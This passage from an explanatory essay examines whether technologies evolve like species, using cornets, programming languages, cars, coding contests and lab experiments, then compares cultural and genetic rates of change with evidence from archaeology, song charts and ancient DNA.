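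In Arthur's alternative, an inventor starts with a problem and solves it by combining existing technologies. GPS, for example, combines satellites, radio transmitters and receivers, computer chips and atomic clocks. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to reach it from four or more satellites. Inventors also exploit newly discovered natural effects, but they need existing technologies to do it. Radar works because metal objects reflect radio waves, and its inventors needed radio equipment to use that effect.

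Arthur calls the making of new technologies by joining existing ones combinatorial evolution. Each new technology can then become part of later ones, although he says in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) that most are useful only for their own purpose. In *Combinatorial evolution*, a 2019 seminar, he said that every technology has a line of ancestors, as every species does. He therefore accepts descent and rejects only the idea that small changes add up to new kinds of machine.

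Whether an invention looks like a leap depends partly on how an observer classifies it. The jet engine was a new way to drive an aircraft, but it contains a compressor and a turbine, which engineers had been improving for decades in factories and power stations. A historian of aircraft engines therefore sees a sudden replacement where a historian of turbines sees an old lineage spreading into aviation.

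### A simulation with logic circuits

Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the theory in 2005 with a computer program that invented logic circuits, which turn patterns of 1s and 0s into other patterns. Arthur describes the program in *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology*. It started with one circuit, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it wired existing circuits together at random. The researchers gave it a list of useful functions, and when a new circuit performed one, the program kept that circuit as a part for further combinations.

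After about 250,000 steps, several runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs, which can form 65,536 patterns, and 9 outputs, which can form 512. There are 512 to the power of 65,536 ways to assign an output pattern to every input pattern, or about 10 to the power of 177,554. Only one of them adds correctly, so a single random draw would almost certainly not produce it.

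The program succeeded because the list also included simpler functions. A circuit that adds single digits might appear after 32,000 steps, and circuits for two-, three- and four-digit numbers soon followed. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate functions from the list, the program never found the complex ones. When a better circuit replaced an old one that contained several specialised parts, those parts lost their use and disappeared too. Slides by Arthur (2016) show that these chains of replacement followed a power law, so small ones were common and very large ones were rare.

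Arthur presents the results as support for a non-Darwinian mechanism. But his program varied circuits at random and kept the ones that met a need, which is blind variation followed by selection. The results are therefore evidence against gradual change but not against selection. The simulation also leaves out the purposeful inventors his theory starts from. And the two researchers supplied the convenient intermediate functions themselves, whereas in real history no one arranged for radio to be needed before radar.

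### Cornets

The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who with Stephen Jay Gould argued that species change in short bursts between long stable periods, also collects cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets. *The evolution of cornets* (Collins, 2012) quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's account of how Eldredge studied his 500 cornets. Eldredge picked 17 traits that varied, such as the placement of the valves and the shape of the horn, and analysed them much as he would analyse trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals.

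Eldredge's first result was a tree of 36 cornets, which New Scientist published in 2003. According to *Cornets* (2013), a blog post about evolutionary networks, the tree looked more like a bush because the same features appeared in many branches at once. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets, in which branches can rejoin.

Two inventions show why the tree failed. In the earliest cornets with piston valves, air passed up or down through the hollow piston. In the late 1830s François Périnet invented a valve that air passes straight across. Around 1855, the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the instrument, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave players a better grip. The table shows when each combination of valve and bell was in production.

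| | Bell on the right | Bell on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Older valve | from the 1820s | by the 1860s |
| Périnet valve | by 1843 | from about 1855 |

If each change had happened only once and cornets had inherited features only from their direct ancestors, at most three of these combinations could exist. The left-hand bell would never appear with the older valve, because it began on cornets with Périnet valves. But makers still sold cheap cornets with the older valve in the 1860s, and they copied the new bell onto them. A tree-building program that assumes simple descent would have to treat this as a second invention of the bell. Eldredge concluded that most of the algorithms biologists use to reconstruct history don't suit artefacts.

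Old designs also returned. A cornet with a deeply curved "shepherd's crook" bell dominated the market from 1855 until about 1900, when it nearly vanished. Eldredge found no better instrument that had replaced it, and he attributed its decline to a taste for modern designs. Makers have since revived it, because they can work from old instruments, catalogues and patent drawings.

According to *Cornets*, nobody else could probably repeat the 2007 analysis. Tëmkin and Eldredge built two trees and a network from the same data, drew the network's cross-links onto one tree, and removed the links that the other tree-building method did not support. Someone who combined the methods differently could get other links. The network is therefore weak evidence of how often makers borrowed. The case for borrowing doesn't depend on it, though, since surviving instruments show that the bell moved onto older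 models.

### Programming languages

Researchers can compare valves and bells, but programming languages have no agreed equivalent of a gene. Valverde and Solé (2015), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, therefore reconstructed their history from links between whole languages. Their summary, *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, explains that they used Wikipedia for data on which languages had influenced which. They then measured the similarity between languages with a method much like the one Amazon uses to recommend products.

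The resulting families matched what specialists already knew. Designers had also borrowed widely across families, and new languages had appeared in bursts. Valverde and Solé connect the bursts to new technological and social niches, which designers filled by combining improved parts of earlier languages. Arthur's theory predicts that new technologies originate through this kind of combination.

Wikipedia's links, however, are a weak substitute for comparing the languages directly. An "influence" might be an entire grammar or a single idea, and famous languages probably have fuller entries than obscure ones. The match with specialist knowledge is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wikipedia's editors rely on what specialists write. The data support descent and borrowing but can't show how large the typical step was.

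Bursts are common elsewhere in technology. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* compares the looms and languages of peoples who speak Kra-Dai languages, a family that includes Thai, and finds that the looms changed in bursts while basic vocabulary changed gradually. It notes similar bursts in the size of seagoing ships. Fossils show bursts too, so the pattern doesn't count against an evolutionary account, but it is only weak evidence for one. A burst in the fossil record can last tens of thousands of years, long enough for ordinary selection over many generations, whereas one person can design a programming language in months.

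### American cars

Another way to compare technology with life is to count how often new kinds appear and old ones disappear, without tracing what descended from what. *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles* (Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to 3,575 car and truck models that 172 manufacturers produced in the United States between 1896 and 2014, using data from eBay's catalogue of vehicle parts. It treats a model's first production year as its origin and its last as its extinction, and estimates the rates of origin and extinction with a method from palaeontology.

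Both rates fell about fourfold over the period, and since the 1980s more models have disappeared than appeared. At the end of the period, the estimates were 0.103 new models and 0.118 extinctions a year for each model in production. With 135 models in production, that is about 14 new models and 16 extinctions a year. At that extinction rate, an average model would last about eight and a half years. Cars are only one industry, but their history shows that a technology can produce new kinds more slowly as it matures.

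Gjesfjeld and colleagues then tested whether the rates followed economic growth, the price of oil or the number of models already on the market. The number of models fitted best by far, and they took this as strong evidence of competition. Their estimates only partly fit that explanation. When more models were on the market, fewer new ones appeared, as expected under competition. But extinctions also became less frequent, when competition should have made them more frequent. Both rates might instead have fallen because a few large firms came to dominate the industry and kept successful models on the market for longer.

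The study also treats manufacturers' model names as lineages. This avoids relying on an expert to decide which features matter, but a name can stay the same while the car changes almost completely. The 2014 Chevrolet Corvette shares little with the 1953 model except the name and the general idea of a sports car. Firms also sometimes sell nearly identical cars under different names. The figures describe product turnover well, but they don't test whether cars descend with modification.

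### The wheel experiment

Histories of finished products can't easily separate selection from insight, because they seldom record what the makers understood. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd and Mesoudi, tried to do so in a laboratory by asking students in France to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it.

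Only two things affected the wheel's speed. It gathered speed more easily when the weights were close to the axle, and it got a better start when they were unbalanced in the right direction. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their results to the next student in the chain. There were 14 chains of five students. After their attempts, the students all answered ten questions about how differently arranged wheels would perform.

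| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the last attempt | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Average score for understanding | 4.6 out of 10 | 4.5 out of 10 |

The fastest possible time was about 23 seconds, so the chains achieved most of the available improvement. But the last students understood the wheel no better than the first. In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories covered only one of the two factors or neither, and students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They tended to try only the arrangements the theory recommended, so they never saw how the other factor affected the wheel's speed.

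In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so they weren't tinkering at random. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a published reply to the experiment, also defends the role of reasoning about how tools work. Derex and his colleagues agree that intelligence plays some part, and in their own data the students' choices clustered in a useful region.

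The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from inheritance and how much from having more attempts, because neither version had one student make all 25 attempts alone. It does show that people can improve a device without being able to explain it, but not that their changes were blind.

### The programming contests

Most technology is much more complex than a wheel with two important properties. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 19 contests that were closer to real engineering, which the software company MathWorks ran over 14 years. Each contest lasted a week and set a problem too hard for anyone to solve exactly in that time, so a better answer was usually possible. Once the organisers had scored an entry, anyone could read and reuse its code. The 47,967 entries are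 an unusually full record of who copied what.

On average, the best entry in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. Most contestants copied the leading entry and changed it slightly, which Miu and colleagues call a tweak. Others submitted something very different from the leading entry, which they call a leap. Only about 6 percent of all entries took the lead. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one overall, but by 16 to one among the entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead.

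Successful leaps brought larger gains than successful tweaks, averaging 0.0033 on a standardised scale compared with 0.0003. But there were 16 successful tweaks for every successful leap, and together those 16 gained about 0.0048, so leaps supplied roughly two-fifths of the progress. The improvement therefore came from both Darwin's small steps and Arthur's new combinations.

Leaps often reused old code as well. Successful leaps took lines from about three recent entries on average, compared with two for successful tweaks. Because copying accumulated over a contest, the average entry contained code that went back to 49 original sources, even though nine out of ten entries drew directly on five or fewer.

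These contests were poor places to look for radical invention, as Miu and colleagues acknowledge. Each had a fixed task, so nobody could win by inventing a program that did something new. Everyone could also see at once which entry was best, and inventors outside a contest rarely get such quick or clear feedback. Entries grew more alike as a contest went on, because people kept refining the leading entry instead of trying other approaches. The size of a change also doesn't show whether its author foresaw the result. A follow-up study, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), found that most of the progress came from contestants who switched between copying and innovating, which suggests judgement more than blind trial.

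### Foresight, borrowing and revival

Unlike genetic mutation, invention is directed variation, because inventors make the changes they expect to help. This weakens the Darwinian description more than any other difference does. An engineer who rejects weak designs on paper, like the apprentice who imagines ten hulls and builds only the best, leaves buyers nothing to select among, so the improvement falls under transmission in the Price equation.

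How much this matters depends on how well inventors can foresee results. Bridge engineers can calculate most of what they need to know before construction begins, but drug developers can't, and about nine in ten of the drugs they test in people never reach the market. The contests were more like drug development, since about 94 percent of entries failed to take the lead even though entrants could usually read the leading code. Selection still mattered a great deal, but it acted on candidates that people had already narrowed down.

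Borrowing across lineages is a weaker objection to the comparison with species, because a design with several parents still has ancestors. Biologists already have methods for reconstructing lineages that join, which Solís-Lemus (2026) reviews in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*. *An evolutionary process without variation and selection (2024)* argues that the amount of borrowing still matters. Natural selection remains a good approximation for organisms, whose lineages join relatively rarely, but joining is so common in culture that the essay proposes a different theory of cultural change.

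If every product took its parts equally from everywhere, parts would have lineages but products would not. Collins raises this problem when he asks whether the "species" should be the instrument or the feature. The contests suggest that borrowing needn't go that far. Half of all entries were more than 90 percent similar to the current leader, so their main ancestor is easy to identify. *Anchored Exploration in Product Evolution (2026)* describes a method for semiconductor designs that allows for both a main ancestor and borrowed features. It links each design to the earlier one it most resembles, then looks separately for features that had appeared only outside that line.

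Borrowing mainly speeds up improvement. If one cornet maker invents a better valve and another a better bell, a third can put both on the next instrument. Two species that can't interbreed can't combine their improvements this way, so each must evolve both for itself.

Reviving old designs mainly saves time too. A maker who copies an instrument from 1860 doesn't have to reinvent it, and the new instrument still has an ancestor, though a distant one. Revival does make "extinction" a misleading word for discontinued car models, because a firm can keep the drawings, whereas a species' genes are lost when it dies out.

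### Machines and their makers

People make each new cornet by following an older instrument or its drawings, so how many descendants a design has depends on makers and buyers. Designs can still evolve, because evolution doesn't require something to reproduce on its own. A virus can't reproduce without the cell it infects, and the seedless navel orange has spread around the world because growers graft its branches onto other trees.

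Viruses and oranges differ in what controls their copying. A virus forces the cell to copy it, so selection favours whatever spreads the virus, even when the host dies. Growers choose which oranges to graft, so selection favours fruit that people like. Machines are more like oranges, because people choose which ones to copy. Changes in fashion caused the shepherd's crook cornet to die out and later to return.

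Arthur says that technology creates itself with human help, much as a coral reef does with the help of small organisms. But the corals are the part that reproduces and evolves. They leave the reef behind, and it stops growing when they die.

Designs can therefore descend with modification for centuries without machines becoming a population that could replace humanity. Selection continues to favour designs that people will make and buy, and a lineage ends when its makers stop making it. Pontiac, which had sold cars since 1926, ended in 2010 because General Motors decided to close the brand.

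## Does culture change faster than genes?

The fourth premise of the telescoping argument is that culture now changes faster than genes. Hawking said it changes millions of times faster, but he compared printed books with DNA. A fair test has to measure both kinds of change in the same unit and over similar lengths of time. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault called the existing evidence anecdotal and set out to compare the two rates systematically.

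### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists often measure how fast a body part changes size in darwins, a unit that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in a million years. The rate is

(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt,

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms make the change proportional, so a whisker and a tusk that both grow 2 percent longer in the same time have the same rate.

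Suppose the average beak depth in a population of finches increases from 10 to 10.2 millimetres in four years. The natural logarithm of the depth rises by 0.0198 in 0.000004 million years, a rate of about 4,950 darwins. Beaks could not keep deepening at this rate for a million years, but the rate can still be expressed per million years, just as a car's speed can be given in kilometres per hour when it drives for only a few minutes.

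The darwin has two drawbacks. If an animal's size changes but its shape doesn't, its volume changes three times as fast in darwins as its length does. The unit also ignores how much individuals differ, although selection can change a varied population more than a uniform one. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich therefore introduced the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations per generation. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical individual is from the average. If the logarithms of the finches' beak depths have a standard deviation of 0.08, and four years is one generation, the rate is 0.0198/0.08, or about 0.25 haldanes.

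The standard deviation has to come from both samples pooled. Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023) explain in *Correction* that, in a study of house mice, they had instead divided each average by its own sample's standard deviation. With that formula, the finches would seem to change by more than 3 haldanes even if their average stayed at 10 millimetres and only the standard deviation rose, from 0.08 to 0.09.

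### Why measured rates fall over longer spans

In 1983 Gingerich compared 521 rates of evolution and found that they depended heavily on the length of time over which they were measured. The table gives his typical values and the amount of change they imply.

| Evidence | Typical span | Typical rate (darwins) | Implied change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection experiments | 3.7 years | 58,700 | 24% |
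| Animals that colonised new places | 170 years | 370 | 6% |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 8,200 years | 3.7 | 3% |
| Fossil animals | 3.8 million years | 0.08 | 36% |

The longest span is about a million times as long as the shortest, and the rate of change falls by nearly the same factor. The amount of change varies far less, and doesn't rise steadily over longer spans.

Measured rates of evolution tend to be lower over longer spans, partly because change often reverses. Finches' beaks may deepen during a drought, when only large seeds are left, and shrink again after wet years, so a biologist who measures them only before and after the cycle sees no change. Millien (2007) points out in *Spurious or Island Effect?* that rates over long spans also average bursts of change with long periods of stability. Bodies also limit how far a trait can change, which lowers its average rate over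 longer spans. A trait that changed steadily in one direction would have the same rate over any span, according to *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, but few traits do this for long.

It is therefore misleading to compare the rate of technological change over a century with the rate of fossil change over a million years. If pots become 4 percent thicker over a century, they change at about 390 darwins, nearly 5,000 times the typical fossil rate in the table, but the colonising animals in Gingerich's data changed about as fast.

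### Perreault's pots and arrowheads

Perreault collected 573 rates of change in human technologies, mostly from North American archaeology, and compared them with 503 rates for animals that biologists had compiled from living populations and fossils. The artefacts included stone points for spears and arrows, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and Iroquois longhouses. He used only one-dimensional measurements, such as length or thickness, and left out animals from laboratories and from places that people had disturbed.

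Before any correction, the technologies averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187. The fastest technology, iron and steel points from Saskatchewan, reached 614,969 darwins, about twice the fastest animal rate. Perreault then fitted a line for each group of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the time span. His model allowed for how rates from the same study tend to resemble each other. The table gives his results for one year and 1,000 years, and what his lines imply for a century.

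| Time span | Animals (darwins) | Technologies (darwins) | Change in animals | Change in technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 100 years | 375 | 1,380 | 4% | 15% |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 6% | 42% |

The lines meet at a span of about a month, with a change of about 1 percent in both. Over longer spans, technology's lead grows, and over 1,000 years its rate is nearly six times as high, far below Hawking's millions. Comparing a century of technology with a million years of animal evolution on the same lines would give a ratio of about 5,500, almost all of it due to the difference in time span.

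Perreault writes that cultural change accumulates faster and faster over time, but his figures support only the claim that it pulls further ahead of biological change. Measured in logarithms, his fitted lines show that a span ten times as long produces about 2.5 times as much change in technology and 1.6 times as much in animals. The average rate of change therefore falls over longer spans in both cases, and it falls more for animals.

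The correction for time span also weakens one argument that history is speeding up. Older sites are usually harder to date precisely, so archaeologists measure change there over longer spans, which lowers the measured rates. In Perreault's data, technologies ten times as old seem to change about 44 percent more slowly. At least part of this difference comes from this imprecise dating, just as coarse grouping of ancient events can make milestones seem more closely spaced towards the present.

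Generation length also matters, since mice can evolve faster than elephants simply because they breed sooner. Perreault therefore recalculated the rates per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils because their generation times are not well known. Technology still changed faster over every time span. In his view, culture lets a long-lived species with a long childhood adapt as quickly as a short-lived one.

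The real gap between cultural and biological rates of change may be larger than Perreault found. When archaeologists see a sudden change in artefacts, they often can't tell whether people changed their habits or newcomers replaced them, so the sample probably misses some of the fastest cultural change. Measurements of size miss even more, because if hunters give up bows for guns, the record of arrowheads stops and the most important change never appears as a rate. Some short-term biological changes may come from animals growing differently in new conditions, with no change in their genes. But Perreault doubts how far his result extends to institutions and social norms, and some crafts hardly change at all. Japanese smiths, for example, made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

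### Noise divided by time

Correcting for time span works only if the measurements contain real change. The biologists O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that rates seem higher over short spans mainly because of error. Every measured rate is the true rate plus an extra amount, the error divided by the time span. There is no reason to expect a smaller error when less time has passed, so over short spans this extra amount makes up most of the measured rate.

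Suppose the average arrowhead never changes, but two samples differ by 1 percent by chance. The calculated rate of change is about 10,000 darwins if the samples are a year apart, 10 if they are 1,000 years apart, and 0.01 if they are a million years apart. Plotted against the time between samples, these rates form a hyperbola even though nothing has evolved.

O'Meara and Beaulieu tested this on five sets of published rates, including Gingerich's. They split each rate into an amount of change and a time span, then randomly shuffled the amounts among the time spans. A water flea's change over one summer might be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9 percent of the variation in rates, while curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6 percent on average. They concluded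 that plots of rates against time are practically uninformative, even with corrections.

Their test shows that the amount of change had little to do with the time available, but it doesn't show that the change was measurement error. Real fluctuations in beak size within narrow limits would give much the same result. Either way, the high rates over short spans are a poor guide to how fast a population can change in one direction over a longer period.

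Neither biologist analysed Perreault's artefacts, but their argument implies that his comparison at one year is almost meaningless. Over one year, a 1 percent error would add more to a rate than the difference between his two rates. His comparison at 1,000 years is more reliable, because the same error would add only 10 darwins and his two rates differ by nearly 290.

The slopes of Perreault's lines also suggest that error isn't the whole explanation. If the rates reflected only a fixed error, a span ten times as long would give a tenth of the rate, a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. His slopes are −0.79 for animals and −0.60 for technologies. An error large enough to explain the 42 percent change in technologies over 1,000 years would produce a rate of about 349,000 darwins over one year, sixteen times the rate he found, so a fixed error can't explain his line for technologies. But errors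 may not be fixed, since older sites often yield fewer pieces with less certain dates, and this could inflate the cultural rates over long spans.

### Songs, novels, medical papers and cars

O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing changes over equal intervals, as researchers do with tree rings. This is easier with modern culture because there are many songs and cars with known dates. In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published a comparison of modern culture with animal populations. Their cultural samples were 17,094 songs, 2,203 novels, 170,577 medical papers and 2,210 car models, according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*.

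The researchers studied 86 percent of the songs that reached the American Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. A computer analysed 30 seconds of each song and scored its harmony and timbre, the quality of its sound. The researchers then measured change in haldanes, a unit based on standard deviations, so that they could compare a song's chords and a finch's beak on the same scale. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) describes about a dozen comparisons with animals, including Darwin's finches in the Galápagos.

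Culture changed at about the same pace as many of the animals. Lambert and his colleagues also found that something often pulled traits back towards a preferred value or pushed them in one direction. In their model of a shifting optimum, a trait stays near the value people like best while that value moves. They thought the force was probably cultural selection, based on people's tastes. Selection may well be part of it, but songwriters' own revisions could have the same effect. Similar rates of change in songs and snails, or a similar pull towards an optimum, don't show that the same process is at work in both.

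The two studies seem to contradict each other, but both can be right. Biologists had studied these particular animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, so the animals represent the "upper limits" of biological change, as Scientific American reports. Perreault used a broader group of animals. Over 30 years, his lines put technology only about three times ahead, and individual rates typically differ from the lines by a factor of roughly four, so choosing fast-changing animals could easily remove the difference.

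The units differ too. Popular songs vary so much that a large change in the average song may be only a small fraction of a standard deviation. Both studies also keep their categories fixed. Lambert and his colleagues could follow changes in novels or cars, but not the invention of film or the replacement of horses by cars. Their results apply to change within an established form, where tastes and practical limits are most likely to hold a trait in place.

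The pace can vary even within one form of culture. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures yearly changes in how often Go players choose each opening, also in standard deviations. Change sped up after the arrival of the internet, reached a brief peak after the computer program AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, and has since slowed. The varying time spans that distort Gingerich's rates can't produce this trend, because every interval is one year.

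### Have human genes been left behind?

Both comparisons set human culture against the bodies of other animals, but the premise is about human genes. If moths with one generation a year and humans with a generation of 29 years changed equally fast in haldanes, the moths would change 29 times as fast per year. So culture that changes only as fast as moths and finches would still change much faster than human genes.

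Some researchers have gone further and treated human genetic change since the ice age as negligible. *Darwin in Mind* describes this as a founding assumption of evolutionary psychology, which studies human behaviour as a product of past natural selection. On this view, human minds are still adapted to hunter-gatherer life because technology changed the world too quickly for genetic evolution to keep up.

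The anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues challenged this view in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007). They examined 3.9 million places where the DNA of living people differs. A new mutation begins on one chromosome, surrounded by that chromosome's other variants. Over many generations, paired chromosomes swap DNA, which breaks up this group. If a variant is common but still sits in a long unbroken stretch of the original DNA, it has probably spread quickly, which suggests that it helped its carriers survive or have children.

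Hawks and his colleagues found hundreds of apparent cases of selection from the last 40,000 years. If selection had always worked at that rate, earlier helpful variants would have spread through the whole population and carried neighboring DNA with them, leaving human DNA at least ten times less diverse than it is. They concluded that selection had sped up greatly. Lab Online's *The evolutionary fast lane* (2007) gives their estimate that the rate over the last 5,000 years was roughly 100 times the earlier rate.

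They proposed two causes. Farming and migration exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates, and population growth supplied more mutations. In his 2026 blog post *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks compares a population a hundred times larger to someone who buys a hundred times as many lottery tickets. His argument is close to Kremer's about inventors, with mutations in place of ideas.

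In a statement from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hawks also claimed that people today differ more genetically from people of 5,000 years ago than those people did from Neanderthals. That can't be true of the genome as a whole, because the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated hundreds of thousands of years ago. At most, it could apply to variants under strong selection.

The 2007 method could detect only recent selection, because the stretches of DNA that reveal it break up over time, so the slower earlier rate was an inference. Other methods gave different counts. In *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome* (2007), Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues identified 101 regions with very strong evidence of a recent sweep. Hawks now says that poor knowledge of past migrations might have inflated his estimate, while the inability to detect selection on older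 variants lowered it.

### Counting selected variants in ancient DNA

DNA from skeletons lets geneticists track a variant as it becomes more or less common, instead of inferring its history from living people. The main difficulty is migration. When farmers from the Near East moved into Europe, the variants they carried became more common there whether or not they were useful.

The largest study so far is by Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues. Their 2024 preprint used DNA from 8,433 ancient people and reported 347 selected regions of the genome. The published version, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), used DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and added 6,438 modern people. For each variant, the researchers tested whether when people lived helped predict how common the variant was,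 after accounting for how closely everyone was related. They found 479 regions with more than a 99 percent probability of selection.

Other studies report far fewer signals of selection. Hawks describes a preprint by Alison Barton and others from the same group, who applied the same method to about 1,800 genomes from East Asia and found 40 selected variants. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reports 31 signals, found using other methods on people from five world regions.

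| Study | People | Signals of selection |
|---|---|---|
| First genome-wide scan of ancient DNA, 2015 | a few hundred | 12 |
| Barton's preprint | about 1,800 | 40 |
| Colbran and colleagues | 7,244, ancient and modern | 31 |
| Akbari's 2024 preprint | 8,433 ancient, 6,510 modern | 347 |
| Akbari and colleagues | 15,836 ancient, 6,438 modern | 479 |

These counts depend as much on the power to detect selection as on how much selection occurred. Larger samples reveal weaker effects, and Colbran and colleagues had to divide theirs among five regions. The counts also depend on the method. Standard statistics would have given too many false positives, so Akbari and colleagues set their threshold partly by checking how often apparently selected variants also affect traits in living people. Of 38 genomic regions that earlier scans had reported outside the main immune genes, 20 failed the new test,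 mostly because those scans had not fully allowed for migration.

Akbari and colleagues also project more than 3,800 cases in all. This figure is much less certain than the 479, because they get it by loosening the threshold until they expect half of 7,689 candidates to be false. Even if the larger figure is right, steady selection in one direction accounts for only about 2 percent of the changes in the frequency of variants. Most of the rest came from migration, chance and other forms of selection.

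Natural selection usually changes gene frequencies slowly. The median selection coefficient was 0.86 percent, which is roughly the advantage in survival and reproduction that someone with two copies of the favoured variant has over someone with none. At that strength, a variant takes about 31,000 years to rise from 1 percent of the population's chromosomes to 50 percent. A variant that starts at 13 percent gains little more than a tenth of a percentage point in an 80-year lifetime. Even at the rates found since the beginning of farming, natural selection on genes could not produce a successor to humankind within a generation.

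Mixing between populations can shorten the wait. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* explains that newcomers can bring in useful variants that are already common. A variant that starts at 20 percent skips about 21,600 of those 31,000 years. Genetic evolution can therefore also involve a kind of borrowing, but only between people who have children together.

### Is human genetic evolution accelerating?

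It is less clear than Hawks says that the ancient DNA confirms his model. If hundreds of variants had been under constant selection for tens of thousands of years, many would by now be universal in some populations and absent from others, but geneticists have found only a few such variants. This could be explained if selection had sped up since farming began, but Akbari and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that the strength and direction of selection have changed over time.

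For example, a variant of the gene TYK2 that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent. It gained 1.5 percentage points per thousand years over the first 6,000 years, but its net gain over the whole 9,000 years was only about a third of a point per thousand years. Reversals like this make recent genetic change look unusually fast, as they do in Gingerich's table.

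The evidence that selection really increased is better for some kinds of trait. Selection on variants that affect blood, immunity, inflammation, the heart or metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Crowding and contact with domestic animals could explain the stronger selection on immunity. In *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues (2026) combined the selection results with genetic studies of disease to identify the immune genes and cells involved.

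The most disputed results concern the mind. Akbari and colleagues found that combinations of variants now associated with higher intelligence-test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common, mostly before 2,000 years ago. This doesn't show that people became more intelligent. Researchers measured these traits in modern industrial societies, and selection in the Bronze Age could not have acted on test scores or years of schooling. The variants also overlap strongly with those that now lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on something else. Hawks adds that genetic scores calculated in one population may predict traits poorly in another, including an ancient one. In Iceland over the last century, by contrast, selection acted against the variants associated with schooling.

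Selection has clearly continued since farming began, and for some traits it has grown stronger. Human genes therefore kept changing after cultural change sped up, which also weakens the stronger claim that culture is simply taking over from genes.

### Lactase persistence

Culture can also cause genetic change, and the best-known example is lactase persistence. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, but in most mammals, including most humans, production falls after weaning. Some people have mutations that keep it going. Different mutations of this kind became common in several dairying populations, but Hawks notes that no such selection occurred where dairy animals were unimportant. These mutations mattered to adults only after people had begun to keep animals for milk and had passed the practice on for many generations.

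Dairying spread much faster than lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult. In 2022 the chemist Richard Evershed and his colleagues reported that Europeans had widely used milk since about 7000 BC, but that lactase persistence was not common until around 1000 BC. People could use milk before the trait spread because making cheese and yoghurt removes much of the sugar. Herders in Mongolia still rely heavily on fermented milk, although few of them have lactase persistence.

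## What could make cultural change speed up?

Early European herders could make cheese because earlier generations had already tamed cattle and goats and learned to fire pots. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for this process, in which each generation builds on what it learned from earlier ones and produces things that no individual could invent alone.

Culture accumulates faster over time only if what people already know helps them add to it, so that each gain makes the next one easier. Otherwise it can keep growing at a steady pace, like a library that adds one book a day. Existing knowledge could help in several ways. Each known technique can become part of a new one. Better techniques can support more people, who together discover more and forget less. Writing, printing and computers let people use ideas from distant places and from the past.

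### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. A wheelbarrow combines a wheel with a lever, so people who have both can invent it and people who have neither cannot. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple equation for innovation by combination:

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), summed from i = 2 to Mₜ.

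Here Mₜ is the number of items at step t, and μ is the share of them that people lose or abandon at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from Mₜ, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield something new. If α is the same for combinations of every size, the sum is α(2^M − M − 1), because M items form 2^M groups, and the sum leaves out the empty group and the M groups of a single item.

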